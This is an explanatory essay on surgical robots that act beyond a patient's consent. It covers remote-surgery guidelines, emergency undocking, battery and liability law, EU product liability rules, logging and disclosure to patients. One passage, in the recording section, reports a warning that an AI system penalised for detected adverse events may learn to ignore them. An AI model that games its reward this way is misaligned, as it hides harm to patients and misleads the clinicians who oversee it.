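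*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few doctors, the study can't rule out a modest decline.

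In both countries the doctors continued to handle the instrument themselves. A surgeon who only watches a robot gets no such practice and might lose more skill. Hospitals should have supervising surgeons operate by hand regularly and rehearse opening an abdomen quickly.

### When the connection fails

Surgeons who operate remotely already have to plan for a lost connection. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Japan Surgical Society's rules, which keep a capable surgeon beside the patient. A remote surgeon may operate part of the time, but the local team must be able to finish without help. The local hospital needs the staff and equipment to switch to ordinary keyhole or open surgery, and an emergency manual with criteria for switching. If something goes wrong, the local surgeon or staff take the lead in deciding whether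 to stop the remote part. Japan has not approved remote surgery without a surgeon in the room.

Under the guidelines, the surgeons also discuss beforehand whether the procedure might change, and record what they decide. They may change it during the operation if both think the change necessary, the guidelines permit the new procedure, and the local team could complete it alone. This rule does not mention whether the patient agreed to the new procedure. A hospital that adapts it for autonomous robots should add the patient's agreement as a condition.

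If our patient had a surgeon at the table, the disagreement between the three views would hardly matter. That surgeon could open her abdomen, as she had agreed, while the robot kept pressing on the artery. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) support this use of the robot in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*. They asked 52 people from ten countries who work in robotic surgery how a team should detach a robot in an emergency. In the final round, all 40 who voted agreed that an arm controlling a bleed should stay in place until the team can control the bleed another way.

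The panel also agreed that a suitably trained assistant may open the abdomen and pack it before the surgeon at the console has scrubbed in. Yet 41 of 42 voters said that the bedside team should not start removing instruments without that surgeon's explicit instruction. This makes sense when the console is across the room, but it could paralyse a team whose surgeon has lost the connection. With remote supervision, the hospital should name someone at the table who can give the instruction. (The panel's answers are opinions, and a third of its members had never experienced an emergency of this kind.)

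### Whose intention was it?

Now suppose the robot opens the patient's abdomen with no surgeon at the table, and nobody has asked her about it. She survives and sues for battery. She has to show that someone touched her intentionally, but no court would currently say that the robot intended anything. O'Sullivan and colleagues call a robot's guilt unthinkable with current technology, because it has neither free will nor a conscience.

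If engineers wrote a rule telling the robot to open the abdomen when nobody answered, they intended the cut, and perhaps so did the hospital that switched the rule on. Courts have long held people liable for setting spring guns, which shoot intruders when nobody is there to pull the trigger. The comparison shows that someone can intend a touching that a device carries out later, on a person they have never met, although a robot meant to save a life is morally very different. If the surgeon saw the robot begin the cut and deliberately let it continue, the patient could argue that the surgeon intended it too.

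Intention is much harder to find if a trained network chose the cut and nobody expected it. The manufacturer might know from testing that such a cut happens in one operation in 10,000. American law can treat a result as intended if a person was substantially certain that it would follow, but the American Law Institute has suggested limiting this to cases where the person knew that the victim would be a particular individual or one of a small group. Knowing that it will happen to some patient somewhere would probably not be enough.

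She might argue instead that the surgeon who started the robot meant it to cut her, and that battery doesn't require an intention to exceed her consent. The ear specialist in *Mohr v. Williams* acted in good faith and could still be liable. But he chose to operate on the left ear, whereas this surgeon chose only to have a gallbladder removed. A court might see the robot's action as more like a slip of the surgeon's hand, which is a matter for negligence law.

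There could be a gap in the law when a surgical robot goes beyond what a patient agreed to. Suppose a robot punctures a harmless cyst on a patient's ovary without her permission, and she recovers completely. If a surgeon had chosen to do this, she could claim battery without proving any injury. If nobody intended the robot to do it, she may have no claim, because negligence and product liability normally require harm. Greater autonomy for robots would then weaken the legal protection of consent without anyone having decided to weaken it. A court or legislature could close the gap by making the hospital answer for its robot's actions as if an employee had chosen them.

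### Surgeon, hospital or manufacturer

Writers disagree about who should answer when a patient is harmed. Jones and Bramstedt hold the surgeon ultimately accountable. Rudzicz and Saqur hold designers and developers responsible for a machine's behaviour, at least while surgeons still start and control its tasks. In Japan, the local surgeon and the head of the local hospital are in principle responsible for remote surgery, and they must settle in writing beforehand whether the remote side will share the responsibility. O'Sullivan and colleagues divide liability by cause, holding the manufacturer liable for a defect, the operator for misuse or medical error, and whoever maintains the robot for poor maintenance.

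Dividing responsibility by what each party could control seems fairest. A surgeon who could not have stopped a cut in time should not be liable for it just because someone must be held liable.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for in our case |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising surgeon | The explanation to the patient, the decision to start, and attention during the operation | Starting without a backup, or missing a warning before the connection failed |
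| Hospital | Staffing, the network, the consent record and training | Leaving nobody at the table who could operate |
| Manufacturer | Which actions the robot can start, its alarms, and what it does when nobody answers | A robot that misreads bleeding or lets go of the artery |

Often no single party will be clearly at fault. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) point out that harm can arise from interactions between parts that different people control. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* similarly notes that the surgeon, assistant, nurse and anaesthetic team have separate positions and roles, which creates several places where things can go wrong.

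Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose standard contract terms for surgical robots, modelled on the terms that exporters and importers use to settle who bears which risks. *The robotic PIANO* proposes that every automated function have a handover plan, override rights and an accountable supervisor. Both ideas would make it easier to identify the right defendant. But a contract between a hospital and a manufacturer should decide only how they share the cost, not whether the patient can recover compensation.

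The EU has made claims against manufacturers easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When a court judges whether the product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

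The directive would help a patient whose artery was torn by a robot, but it does less to protect consent. The damage it covers includes death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A patient who was merely angry about a successful operation she had never agreed to would recover nothing under it. The directive leaves a surgeon's own mistakes to national law, and it doesn't apply in England.

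O'Sullivan and colleagues reject the argument, which manufacturers might make, that nobody can answer for a robot whose behaviour is unpredictable. A robot learns within a framework that its designers set, they argue, and behaviour unpredictable enough to injure people is itself evidence of a defect. The European Parliament worried in 2017 that existing rules would fail because of this unpredictability, and asked the European Commission to consider giving advanced robots a legal personality of their own. O'Sullivan and colleagues fear that this would let manufacturers escape responsibility.

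*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes compensating patients without requiring them to prove fault. This would spare an injured patient a long dispute between the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. It would not replace claims about consent, because a patient who was operated on without permission may want someone to admit that this was wrong, even if it did not injure her.

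### What to record and what to tell her

Any of these claims would depend on knowing what happened. O'Sullivan and colleagues recommend a "flight recorder" that stores what the robot's sensors detected, its internal state and what it did. They warn that this record may not explain the behaviour of a complex network. Even so, it could establish most of what matters for consent. The Japanese guidelines require the console to record every switch of control between the local and remote surgeons.

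For our patient, the important entries might look like this.

| Time | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Robot loads the latest version of her consent record | Shows which limits it was working to |
| 10:14:05 | Connection to the supervising surgeon fails | Shows when supervision ended |
| 10:14:20 | Robot detects bleeding and saves the video | Lets an expert judge whether the emergency was real |
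| 10:14:22 | Robot starts pressing and sounds the alarm | Shows whether it stabilised her promptly |
| 10:16:30 | Robot compares holding still with opening the abdomen, and saves its score for each | Shows what it was about to do, and on what basis |
| 10:16:40 | A surgeon reaches the table and takes control | Shows who made the decisions from then on |

The recorder should store the original video and not just the network's output. Rudzicz and Saqur warn that a system penalised for all the adverse events it detects may learn to ignore them. A log of only detected events would then make a bad operation look uneventful.

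Hospitals should also keep the log for years. Once the relevant duties under the EU's AI Act apply to medical devices, hospitals will have to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. In Jones and Bramstedt's case of the missed cancer, the patient came back six months after her operation, when a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might be about to delete the evidence. She also hadn't known that an AI-assisted robot had taken part, so she would have had no reason to ask for the log.

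Someone therefore has to tell the patient without waiting for her to ask. In England, hospitals have a legal duty to inform patients about unexpected incidents that cause at least moderate harm or prolonged psychological harm, to apologise, and to follow up in writing. If a robot punctured a harmless cyst without permission, the incident might not meet that threshold. Doctors' professional duty is wider because it also covers things that go wrong and cause distress. The safest rule is to tell her about every step outside her consent, whether or not it harmed her.

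The surgeon should tell the patient in person what the robot found, what it did, whether she had agreed to it, and what it means for her health. The surgeon should also tell her who decided, since the patients whom Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the surgeon did and what the robot did. Saying only "We had to open your abdomen" would leave that out. If the robot decided because nobody was answering, the surgeon should say so and explain why nobody was.

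The hospital should also report the event. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues call for a standard system for reporting adverse events in robotic surgery. That system should cover steps outside a patient's consent even when the patient recovers well, because the same software may do the same thing in another hospital.
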